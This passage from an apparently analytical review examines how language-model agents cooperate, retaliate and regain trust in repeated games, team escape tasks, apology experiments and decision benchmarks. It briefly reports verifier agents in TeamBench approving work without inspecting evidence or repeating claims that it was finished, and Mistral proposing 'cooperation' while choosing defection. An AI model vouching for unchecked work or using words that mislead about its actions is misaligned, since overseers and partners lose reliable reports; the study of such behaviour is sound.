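| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

The model had seen only the public goods game in training, so it didn't simply memorise which option to pick, because the cooperative option has a different label in other games such as the traveler's dilemma. Training hardly changed its scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding. However, cooperation still collapsed in 12 to 25% of traveler's dilemma runs at some history lengths.

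But 98% of reasoning selected in this way ended in cooperation, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. They did not train a comparison model on cooperative choices with another kind of reasoning. They also did not report how the trained model treats a partner that keeps defecting. If it cooperates with every partner, it would score close to 100% against its own copies and lose heavily against an exploiter.

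### What happens when models don't reason first

If written reasoning contributes to models defecting again after seeing past defections, removing it should increase cooperation. Liu and colleagues tested this by repeating the games with instructions to give only the choice. For each model, they highlight the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most. With 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game without reasoning and 7% with it, and Qwen2.5-Coder cooperated 85% of the time in the traveler's dilemma without reasoning and 8% with it.

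Picking the worst game for each model exaggerates the usual effect. Across all 28 combinations at that history length, reasoning came with less cooperation in 17, more in four and no change in seven. Gemma cooperated 53% of the time in the public goods game when it reasoned and never when it didn't. The averages over all 28, again calculated from the published rates, give a fairer comparison:

| | No record | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
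|---|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 23% | 77% | 50% |
| Choice only | 52% | 75% | 60% |

Cooperation fell by 27 points between two and 80 rounds with reasoning and by 15 without, so reasoning seems to make the decline worse but isn't its only cause. With two rounds, reasoning made almost no difference to cooperation on average. If reasoning generally led agents to act selfishly, it would have lowered cooperation there too.

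The gap in the first column agrees with earlier work on games with no earlier rounds. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a single-round public goods game in a group of four, with contributions doubled. It cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation by 58%.

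They also found less cooperation in models built to reason. Out of 100 single public goods games, GPT-4o cooperated in 96 and o1 in 20, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 100 and its reasoning version in 2. The effect was small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated in 99 games normally and 93 with extended thinking. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 23 games, and DeepSeek-R1 in none.

A selfish player should defect in a game played once, so the reasoning models' choice was in a sense correct. Li and Shirado also had groups play ten rounds, where defection has worse consequences. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points by the end, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less as well. But Li and Shirado told the agents only that future interactions were uncertain,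 not that the same group would play again, so an o1 agent that treated each round as a single game would have been interpreting the instructions reasonably.

Liu and colleagues told their models that they would almost certainly meet again, and with a two-round record, models could reason and still cooperate. Reasoning models in ALIGN, the gossip experiment, likewise helped almost only when helping was in their interest. Reasoning seems to make models more responsive to incentives, and when the visible record is mostly defection, the incentive is to defect too. Removing reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. Without it, Gemma contributed 79% of the time in the public goods game when the history was three rounds long and never at any other length, and nothing about the game explains the difference.

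### One defection, and whether erasing it helps

Even a short record can make an agent unforgiving. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. It gave one-word answers with no written reasoning, so deliberation can't have been the cause.

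GPT-4's apparent grudge may have been exploitation. The prompt gave it the number of rounds, and its partner kept cooperating whatever it did, so defecting every time earned the most. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds.

When the instructions mentioned that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in round 3, after seeing one defection and one cooperative move. The moves in the record were the same as before, so a sentence about how to interpret them was enough to change the response. The result comes from a model released in 2023, but telling agents that partners make mistakes is easy, and Liu and colleagues didn't try it.

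*Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 workshop paper by Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, tested whether deleting defections from the record restores cooperation. Two OpenAI and two Google models each played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. After 14 rounds, the researchers either left the record alone, removed the partner's defections, or cut the record to the last three or seven rounds.

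When Monoli and colleagues removed the defections from the record, cooperation fell by 5.1 percentage points. It fell by 4.4 points when they cut the record to three rounds, by 7.0 when they cut it to seven and by 5.4 when they left it alone. The experiment therefore shows no clear effect of erasing anything, although they conclude that erasing the evidence deepens the collapse. In half the runs the models never saw a record, so changing it could not have affected them. Cooperation still fell by 0.7 to 6.0 points in those runs, which gives an idea of how much the figures vary by chance.

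The study shows how quickly a record can change a model's behaviour. The models that could see the record all cooperated in the first round, but hardly any did after one defection. Over the first 14 rounds they cooperated 17% of the time, half as often as the models without a record. A fall in cooperation is a failure only if the partner would have cooperated in return. These models were right to cooperate less, because each cooperative move against this partner lost them a point.

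Monoli and colleagues also had some agents write reflections on the game, which stayed in the context when the record changed. These agents' cooperation fell by 8.3 points after the change, compared with 2.7 for the others. The gap was almost as large when nobody changed the record (7.8 points against 2.9), so it doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that the agents' own arguments for defecting outlasted the evidence behind them. That could well happen, though, and a developer who cleared the record would then also have to clear the agent's notes.

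### Partners that are not copies

Two copies of the same model tend to react to a bad record in the same way, which makes it harder for either to break a run of defections. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested language models against more varied partners, in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 240 strategies that other researchers had written as programs. One is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. The models saw every earlier round of a match. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round.

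The models often settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative programs and moved towards defection against aggressive ones, which suggests that a growing record doesn't lead them to defect against every partner. Singh and colleagues describe the models as nice (they don't defect first), quick to retaliate and generous, which are the traits of the best programs.

Their figures are too inconsistent to support much more than that. They write in the abstract that the models adapted to a sudden change of strategy at least as fast as people, but in the introduction that the models were slower. Their results table gives 3.7 rounds for the model and 5.4 for people, though they tested only ten people. It also gives an average payoff of 4.25 points for a model that cooperated 81% of the time. Under the stated payoffs, that model could average at most about 3.4, even if its partner always cooperated.

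Some evidence suggests that cooperation also grows with experience. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), penalties in repeated prisoner's dilemmas generally fell from round to round for Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which indicates increasing cooperation. Playing more rounds isn't quite the same as seeing more of the same game's history, but these models at least did not become less cooperative as the record grew.

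### How memory can be both necessary and harmful

In theory, a record of just one round can be enough to make cooperation possible, because it lets players respond to each other. But mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so having a record doesn't determine which one a particular pair reaches. In the experiments, that depends on what happens after the first few defections, when a longer record can harm cooperation.

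If agents cooperate only when they see no defections, a pair that sees the last two rounds needs two consecutive rounds without a defection to clear its record, while a pair that sees the last 80 needs 80. Real models are less strict, but any reluctance to cooperate after a defection lasts longer when the defection stays visible longer. New defections then enter the record before the old ones drop out. A shorter record makes it easier for cooperation to resume because defections disappear from it sooner. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which long memory also reduced cooperation among people.

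This also explains why the invented records raised cooperation above the level with two real rounds alone. They gave the models a long history without the accumulated retaliation. If the pair never starts defecting, as in most of the prisoner's dilemma games, a longer record only gives the models more reasons to keep cooperating.

A careful reader should be more forgiving of a single lapse when the record is long. One defection in two rounds is half of what the model knows about its partner, while one in 80 could easily be an accident. If the partner keeps defecting, a longer record makes that clearer, and it is sensible to refuse to cooperate. In Liu and colleagues' study, each model's partner was a copy doing the same thing, so the results don't distinguish models that overreacted to a few early lapses from models that responded reasonably to a partner that had already stopped cooperating.

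A short record can also be risky with some partners. If a partner defected every third round, an agent that sees only the last two rounds would see no defections a third of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents could summarise or selectively forget their past instead, but they have not tested either.

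## How trust is gained, lost and regained over repeated work

In most of the repeated games so far, a model played against a copy that reacted to its moves, so the model could have partly caused the copy's bad record. Members of a working team, by contrast, want the same result, but a teammate may get its part wrong, and checking its work takes time and money. *Trust Between AI Agents*, by Yujiao Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies this problem with a teammate whose mistakes are scripted, so the teammate's record doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

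### A game in which checking costs a coin

Four agents, A to D, have to escape from a room by entering a four-part password. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows only its own puzzle. For the other three, it sees which agents stand behind an answer but not the answer itself. Every agent starts with four coins, and in each round it can do one of three things:

- pass
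- pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently
- volunteer a password built from the answers on file, including ones it hasn't seen

If the volunteer's password is correct, every surviving agent escapes with its remaining coins, but if it is wrong, the volunteer dies. Agents that die score nothing. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random, so checking indefinitely is also dangerous.

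A, B and C run on the model under test, and D is the scripted teammate. Nobody tells the agents when D is wrong. They can discover it by checking D's puzzle and getting a different answer, or suspect it when a volunteer dies, which shows only that some part of the password was wrong.

The agents carry a running written summary from one game to the next. Chen counts how many checks A, B and C make per game and compares this with the same model's count when it plays without the summary. Checking less than this baseline counts as trust. A raw count would mostly reflect how often each model checks by default, since GPT-5.4-mini made 1.9 checks per game without the summary and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 6.2.

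### Trust in a reliable team

The table shows average checks per game, excluding games in which D was wrong. The figures in brackets are checks of D's puzzle. They are approximate because they come from multiplying the published averages.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 (1.2) | 1.3 (0.2) | 2.1 (0.5) |
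| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 (1.3) | 2.2 (0.5) | 2.2 (0.5) |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 (0.2) | 0.4 (0.1) | 1.2 (0.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.0) | 2.8 (0.8) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 (0.3) | 1.2 (0.1) | 2.3 (0.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 (1.6) | 5.7 (1.4) | 5.2 (1.1) |

When D was reliable, the first four models cut their checks by about 60 to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed and still checked almost six times a game. GPT-5.4-mini's smaller drop is statistically significant in the main results but not in the appendix.

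Most of the checks that disappeared were of A, B and C. GPT-5.1 made 2.4 fewer checks per game overall but only about 0.1 fewer of D, whose puzzle it rarely checked in the first place. Even for Opus, D accounts for less than a third of the drop. Chen describes the drop as trust in a proven partner, but it is better evidence that models come to trust a team, or a routine that works, than one particular member.

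Models don't always apply what they learned in one game to the next. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports weak adaptation across games in a task where players had incomplete information about one another's choices. Chen's agents had an easier task because the only thing that changed in their game was whether D was right.

### What a failure changes

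When D got the first game wrong and the next ten right, most models checked more than they did with a D that had never failed. The failure came before trust had formed, so it limited how much trust developed. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.1 still checked much less than they did without memory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro returned to its no-memory level.

To test how failures affect established trust, Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then fail twice. Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game, compared with 1.3 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2. The averages of 2.5 and 2.9 include the three games before the failures, so they only roughly measure how the models reacted.

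Chen concludes that after one early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro direct their extra checks at the teammate that failed, D, while the Claude models recheck the whole team. Compared with play without memory, the share of checks aimed at D rose from 7% to 48% in GPT-5.1 and from 3% to 28% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. It stayed at about 24 to 25% in Claude Opus and Sonnet.

The models divide less neatly when compared by number of checks rather than by share. Compared with a team whose D never failed, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 0.8 more checks of D but also 1.4 more of teammates that had done nothing wrong, the largest such increase of any model. Opus roughly tripled its checks of D and increased its checks of the others by about a third. Sonnet showed no reaction to the early failure on average, but the comparison hides a small one, because the average for a D that never fails includes the first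 game, when nobody has a record and checking is high, while the other average leaves that game out.

Rechecking everyone can be fair to the innocent, because when a volunteer's death is the only sign of trouble, any of the four answers could have caused it. An agent has good reason to single out D only after someone has checked D's puzzle and reached a different answer. Chen doesn't report how often the agents had that evidence, so some of the difference between models may come from differences in the evidence they had.

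Chen's earlier preprint, *Trust under fire* (2026), observed that agents in single-model settings checked too much after a failure. The six-model comparison adds a baseline without memory, which makes it possible to distinguish renewed suspicion from ordinary caution.

### Two failures together or apart

The models were slower to regain trust in a teammate than to gain it in the first place. Within a few games, they stopped making most of their checks on a teammate with a clean record. When a teammate failed at the start, they came to trust it again only gradually, and by the eleventh game most models still checked it more often than one with a clean record.

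A model that only counted successes and failures would do the same. If its counts started at one success and one failure, it would estimate the chance of a mistake at 1 in 12 after ten right answers. If D failed once before those ten right answers, the estimate would be 2 in 13, and D would need 21 right answers after the failure, rather than ten, to bring it down to 1 in 12.

The timing of two failures is harder to explain. The published figures for all the schedules cover only the two Claude models:

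| Games in which D was wrong | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 59% | 2.15 | 45% |

After two failures in a row at the start, both models aimed more than half their checks at D. When the second failure came in game 5 instead, Opus aimed 37% of its checks at D and Sonnet 24%. The timing barely changed the total number of checks.

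Simple counting can't produce this difference. Both schedules end with two failures in 11 games, so the counting model above would put the chance of another mistake at 3 in 13 regardless of their order. A model that gave recent games more weight should estimate a higher chance when the failures are spread out, because the second one is more recent, but the Claude models were less suspicious in that case.

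Part of the gap comes from how the averages are calculated. When D fails in games 1 and 5, three of the nine counted games come before the second failure, when D has failed only once. If Opus had aimed 25% of its checks at D in those three games and 53% in the other six, its average would be about 43%, not far above the actual 37%. The same calculation for Sonnet gives about 46%, but the actual figure was 24%, so its result needs another explanation.

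The agents may also have seen different evidence. A model that is wary after a mistake in game 1 is likely to catch a second one in game 2. If the second mistake comes in game 5, the model may have relaxed and missed it, or seen a volunteer die without learning which answer was wrong. The agents' summaries may therefore record fewer than two failures, even though the script contains two in both cases.

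Chen suggests that the summaries cause this. Two failures in a row are easily summarized as "D is unreliable", and later summaries can repeat that judgment long after the details are gone. The agents are more likely to record one failure followed by three good games as a slip. Like the Avalon players with their notes, they can't go back and recount the games.

Work on memory tools, which condense conversations into stored facts, offers some indirect support for this. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that two such tools turned a tentative remark about someone's promotion into a flat statement of their access rights. Agents generally acted on the flat statement but discounted the claim when it was hedged. Both tools updated the stored fact if a correction appeared in the same conversation, so a label like "unreliable" need not be permanent. However, these were constructed cases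 about access rights, and no agent was judging a teammate.

The wording of a record seems to matter less when nothing is left out. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, presented the history of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. In games between two copies of a model, the format significantly changed cooperation only for GPT-5.2, and by at most 6 percentage points. Rewording the description of the player's character changed the same model's cooperation by 75 points, so the experiment could have detected a large effect. None of the versions was a summary written by the model itself. Testing Chen's explanation directly would require rerunning the two schedules with a full log instead of the summary.

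A cluster of failures didn't always have a strong effect. Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at D after two adjacent failures in games 4 and 5 than after two failures spread apart, which contradicts the study's caption. Three good games at the start may have protected D's reputation. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D after the failures in games 4 and 5, compared with 55% after two failures at the start, even though the failures in games 4 and 5 were more recent.

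GPT-5.1 (92% versus 82%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (43% versus 21%) showed the opposite pattern. Chen interprets this as lasting suspicion of a partner that broke an established record. It may also be because these two models had three fewer games to recover.

### Whether fewer checks mean trust

A model might check less because it has learned that checks are expensive and rarely find anything. Chen replies that a model that was only saving coins would cut back however D behaved. This answers the objection well for Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all checked more after an early failure. It works less well for Sonnet, which made between 2.1 and 2.2 checks per game in every schedule except the one with mid-run failures. But D's record did affect where Sonnet aimed its checks, so saving coins doesn't fully explain its behavior either.

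General caution is easier to rule out, because Chen compares each model with memory to the same model without it. But the version without memory lacks experience of the game as well as D's record, and an agent that has escaped ten times knows which routine works. Chen quotes one Opus agent as relying on D's record, but the agent wrote that earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern", which could mean that it trusted D, the other copies of Opus or the routine.

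The summary could also contain advice, such as to volunteer at once without checking. Chen points out that both versions have the same prompt apart from the summary, and argues that trust based on history means writing down a partner's record and acting on it. That is fair if the summary contains the record, but an agent given only the advice would treat a complete stranger the same way. Replacing D with a newcomer after ten good games, while keeping the summary unchanged, would show how much of the trust was specific to D. The raw logs are public, so anyone could also check what the summaries contained.

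The samples are small, with five runs for each model when D was always right and ten for each schedule of failures. Sonnet aimed a smaller share of its checks at D after three early failures than after two, which is hard to explain by trust and may be chance. Chen treats the differences between models as descriptive. The puzzles are also simple arithmetic, and D never reacts to being checked, so models might behave quite differently with a teammate on a long coding task.

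### What the models earned

GPT-5.1 earned the most under every schedule, from 3.8 coins per agent with a reliable D to 2.6 when D failed three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash always earned the least, between 0.7 and 1.2. The ranking of the other models depended on the schedule. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when D was always right but fell to 1.9 coins when D failed twice at the start. Sonnet earned less than Gemini 3.1 Pro with a reliable D (3.1 coins), but its earnings fell less when D failed (to 2.7).

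The next table covers all the schedules in which D failed. The death rates come from combining the published survival rates with the causes of death.

| Model | Checks per game | Agents that survived | Died because nobody volunteered | Died after a wrong password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.9 | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.7 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 83% | 14% | 3% |
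| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.9 | 75% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 44% | 56% | under 1% |

Indecision caused 99% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deaths and 68% of GPT-5.1's. Checking saved about one Gemini 2.5 Flash agent in 20 from wrong passwords, but the delay killed many more.

Chen concludes that models that form trust earn more. But GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust by Chen's measure and still earned 3.4 coins with a reliable D, as much as Opus and more than Sonnet. It had made few checks from the start. Models earn more in this game by making few checks, whether they learned to make fewer or started that way. A reluctance to commit could also cause both the checking and the deaths, without any distrust of teammates.

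The game's rules discourage checking. Suppose an agent believes that D is right with probability *q*, that the other answers are sound and that nobody else will volunteer this round. Volunteering at once is worth 4*q* coins on average. Checking D first costs a coin and takes a round, during which the agent has a one in four chance of dying, so it is worth at most ¾ × 3, or 2.25 coins. Volunteering without checking is therefore better if *q* is above about 0.56. That threshold would rise to 0.75 if waiting killed nobody, and to 0.99 if each agent also had 100 coins instead of four.

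So Chen's warning against making agents check everything applies where delays do serious harm and mistakes do fairly little. In other settings the problem is too little checking. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of agents with separate roles, found that the agents responsible for checking work often approved it without inspecting the evidence, or repeated the claim that it was finished. Deciding how much checking a task needs requires a reference calculation like the one in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026).

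### Apologies and compensation

D never explains a mistake or apologises for one, so it can regain trust only by being right. An explanation can matter. GPT-4, for example, was more forgiving after a warning about mistakes. An apology, however, comes from the party at fault, and it is only talk unless that party gives something up.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested apologies between copies of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. They told two agents how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, for example that the first had defected and got no penalty while the second had cooperated and got 10 penalty points. Each agent then decided whether to send an apology of at most 30 words. After seeing each other's decisions and messages, both chose a move for the next round.

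In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. In this example, a transfer of five points would leave each agent with five. The table shows what happened after the first agent exploited the second. The first two columns come from the experiment with words only.

| Model | Apologiser then cooperated | Exploited partner then cooperated | Apologies with compensation | Average transfer | Both cooperated after compensation |
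|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 1 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually cooperated after apologising, but they apologised almost every time they had defected, so it is impossible to tell whether they would have cooperated just as often without apologising. Claude cooperated 73% of the time when it apologised and 41% when it didn't. Mistral was sometimes less likely to cooperate after apologising. When both sides had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it didn't.

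Ufeoshi and colleagues stress that these are associations, because the models chose when to apologise and how much to pay. The Gemini results come closest to showing an effect on the partner. All eight partners that received compensation cooperated, but only four of the 22 that received just an apology did. A split this sharp would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The partner's only input is text, so something in that text must have made the difference. It could have been the payment, the wording that came with it or the version of the penalties used in the game.

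The models that paid more on average had more success, and Gemini's average was exactly the amount that evens out the penalties. A partner may respond to a fair settlement but not to a token one. With only four models, other differences between them could explain the pattern just as well. Claude's results are also evidence against a simple benefit from paying, since both agents cooperated after nine of its 16 apologies without compensation and only three of 14 with it.

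Some of the apparent hypocrisy was confusion over labels. The two moves were called Option A and Option B, and Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing A, which was defection. Mistral did this in all 30 cases where compensation was available to it after being exploited, and each time it then chose A, as it had literally proposed. An operator who read only the friendly wording would have expected B, and a partner might have too.

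This experiment can't show whether a repaired relationship lasts, because the agents had not really played the round they apologised for and made only one move afterwards. In Chen's game, D could apologise after its first mistake, or pay for its teammates' next few checks, and the following ten games would show whether they trusted it again sooner than if it had done neither.

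## Whether models draw the right conclusion from a partner's record

A model that checks more often after its partner makes a mistake has reacted to the evidence, but not necessarily in the right way. The extra checks might be more trouble than another mistake would be, or the model might use the partner's work regardless of what they show. To judge the reaction, researchers must work out what a sensible decision-maker would have done with the same record and the same downsides to checking and to mistakes.

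### From a record to a decision

The beta reputation rule, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002, turns a record into an estimate. If a partner has behaved well *g* times and badly *b* times, the estimated chance that it will behave well next time is

(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2).

A partner with eight good dealings and two bad ones has an estimated chance of success of (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of failure. The added 1 and 2 come from starting the count at one success and one failure, as in the analysis of Chen's game. These starting counts give a partner with no record an estimate of 0.5 and keep a single good dealing from counting as proof.

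The right decision also depends on the costs. Suppose the partner's record suggests a 25% chance of failure, and a check costs 1 and always prevents the loss from a failure. If a failure costs 10, relying on the partner without checking loses 2.5 on average, so the model should check. If a failure costs 3, the average loss is only 0.75, so the model shouldn't check. The record and the estimate are the same in both cases, so the number of checks alone doesn't show how well a model has read the record.

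*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that act on stored information, proves that a check is worth nothing if its result can't change the decision. Suppose the check in the example is right only 90% of the time, and the model could redo the work itself at a loss of 4. A passed check lowers the chance of failure from 25% to about 4%, and a failed check raises it to 75%. If a failure means a loss of 5, the model should use the work even after a failed check, because the expected loss of 3.75 is still less than 4. If a failure means a loss of 120, the model should redo the work even after a passed check, because the expected loss from using it is about 4.3. In either case, the model shouldn't accept any loss to run the check, however unsure it is about the partner.

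### A benchmark with a known best choice

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, by Mengdi Chu and Jintao Huang of Ohio State University, extends this kind of calculation to 324 scenarios of working with imperfect partners. Each scenario has three successive decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner, help it improve or take over. The prompt states the probabilities and costs, so a program can calculate the best choice for each one.

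Let *h* be everything the model knows so far, including its past actions and what it has observed, and let *a* be an action open to it at stage *t*. The expected cost of that action, counting everything that follows, is

*Q*ₜ(*h*, *a*) = *E*[*c*ₜ | *h*, *a*] + Σₒ *P*(*o* | *h*, *a*) *V*ₜ₊₁(*h*, *a*, *o*).

The first term is the average cost at this stage, including fees and losses. The sum covers each thing *o* that the model might observe next, and weights the cost of the remaining stages by how likely that observation is. *V* is the cost of the best available action:

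*V*ₜ(*h*) = minₐ *Q*ₜ(*h*, *a*), with *V*₄ = 0.

The third stage is the last, so the program starts there, finds the best action for every possible history, and works back to the first. Under this standard, information is valuable only if it leads to better choices later.

In one scenario, the model assigns a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being skilled. A skilled partner succeeds 90% of the time and an unskilled one 30%. The model can delegate for free or pay for a backup, which guarantees the result but gives no evidence about the partner. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change resets the partner's skill at X, leaving it equally likely to be skilled or unskilled.

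If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is skilled at X rises to 87.5%, then falls to 72.5% after allowing for the software change. Delegating the last job then has an expected loss of 3.18, which is less than the 3.5 the backup costs. If the partner fails at the first job, delegating has an expected loss of 5.88, so the backup is better. The result of the Y job is irrelevant to the last decision because the two skills are independent, so it would be a mistake for a model to become more cautious after a failure at Y.

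Chu and Huang tested seven models, with these results:

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Bought a needless test (of 32) | Skipped a useful test (of 42) | Paid slightly more at first to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
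| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

The scores for DeepSeek and Qwen understate their judgment. An answer that the scoring program couldn't read counted as an error and ended the scenario. Judging from the number of stages these models never reached, at least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 errors and 49 of Qwen's 158 were unreadable answers. DeepSeek's choices were worse than the best option by an average of only 1.2% of the gap between the best and worst options, a smaller shortfall than any other model's except Sol's.

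### Too much protection and too many tests

Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories to test whether models choose the best action, as well as whether they react to the history. The best action differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in five. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their choice in all 31 pairs where the best action differed and kept it in the other five. However, Sonnet chose the best action in both histories in only 31 of the 36 pairs, compared with 35 for Gemini and 34 for DeepSeek.

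In one pair, a partner's work either passes or fails a quality check, and the model then picks a contract for the remaining jobs. The best choice is the ordinary contract after a pass and a more expensive performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract after a failure, so they paid for more protection than they needed in both cases. A study that measured only whether behaviour changed would have counted this as a success.

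The needless tests came from scenarios in which the model could test either of two partners before work began, and one of them might later be replaced. Of the 108 needless tests, 107 went to the partner that would stay. The models apparently understood that testing a partner about to leave was of little use, but they didn't compare the value of what they would learn with the fee. In one case, all the models except Sol paid 0.30 for a test that saved 0.046 on average.

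For 61 of the 108 tests, the expected saving was zero even before the fee, because the result could refine the model's estimate of the partner but could not lead to a better choice. In 17 scenarios neither available test had any value, yet Sonnet bought a test in 15 of them and Gemini did in 12.

Some of these mistakes did little harm. The test that cost 0.30 raised the expected total by about 2.5%, from 10.01 to 10.26. Outside a benchmark, there might also be good reason to doubt the probabilities a model is given, which would make an extra test a reasonable precaution. Here, the models were instructed to use only the stated rules.

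### Learning from ordinary work

A model can also learn about a partner by working with it. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice costs slightly more at first but provides information that improves later choices. In one of them, two advisers each suggest a route, and the model can follow one adviser or reserve both routes. Following one adviser has a slightly higher expected immediate cost (1.860, compared with 1.837), but it shows whether that adviser was right. Reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked. Over all three stages, following one adviser costs 8.68 and reserving both costs 9.28.

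Sonnet made the best first choice in only one of these 15 scenarios. Seven of them had a counterpart in which the model could pay for an audit to get similar information, and Sonnet bought the audit in all seven. It also bought more needless tests than any other model. Perhaps it responds more to the words "test" and "audit" than to the value of the information. That explanation doesn't fit Haiku, which bought 21 needless tests but only one of the seven useful audits.

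Several models also favored the immediate gain when choosing which partner to help. In an assembly task, Sonnet helped the weaker partner, whose success rate would rise by 22.5 percentage points, compared with 15.8 points for the stronger one. Helping the stronger partner would have been better, with a total cost of 12.4 instead of 14.3, because the later work depended more on that partner.

### What the exact probabilities changed

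If models make poor choices because they misjudge their partners, giving them the correct estimates should help. Chu and Huang tested this in 24 scenarios by adding to every prompt the exact probability of each state the partners could be in. They did not tell the models which action was best.

Adding the probabilities had a mixed effect. The seven models made 396 decisions in which the history was the same with and without the probabilities and both answers were valid. With the probabilities, the models corrected 18 errors and made 10 new ones. Haiku corrected six and made five new ones, and Luna corrected four and made three. Qwen had the largest apparent gain, from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, mostly because it gave more answers that the program could read. Among valid answers, it corrected only two errors.

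Each model played each scenario only once, so some of these changes may be random variation rather than an effect of the probabilities. The models had also made few errors in these scenarios before they were given the probabilities. Still, the errors that remained couldn't come from a wrong estimate of the partner unless the model didn't use the probabilities it was given.

### Following the present answers instead of the record

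The benchmark states how reliable partners usually are, but a model on a real team often has to judge this from their past answers alone. Their current answers are also in the context and may influence the model more than they should. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how models weigh partners' past answers against their current ones.

Zhou and colleagues gave a model a new problem, two peers' answers to it, and a record of both peers' answers to five earlier problems. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The record didn't show which past answers were correct, so the model had to work that out. They trained the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 by rewarding correct final answers.

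They then changed the peers' behaviour in two ways. In the Flip test, the peer with the good record gives a wrong answer and the peer with the bad record gives the right one. A model that trusts the record should do much worse. In the All-Wrong test, both peers are wrong, so a model can succeed only by solving the problem itself. These are the results when the peers gave answers without reasoning:

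| Model and problems | Trained to work alone | With peers, usual test | Flip | All-Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 64.9% | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama, mathematics | 37.8% | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
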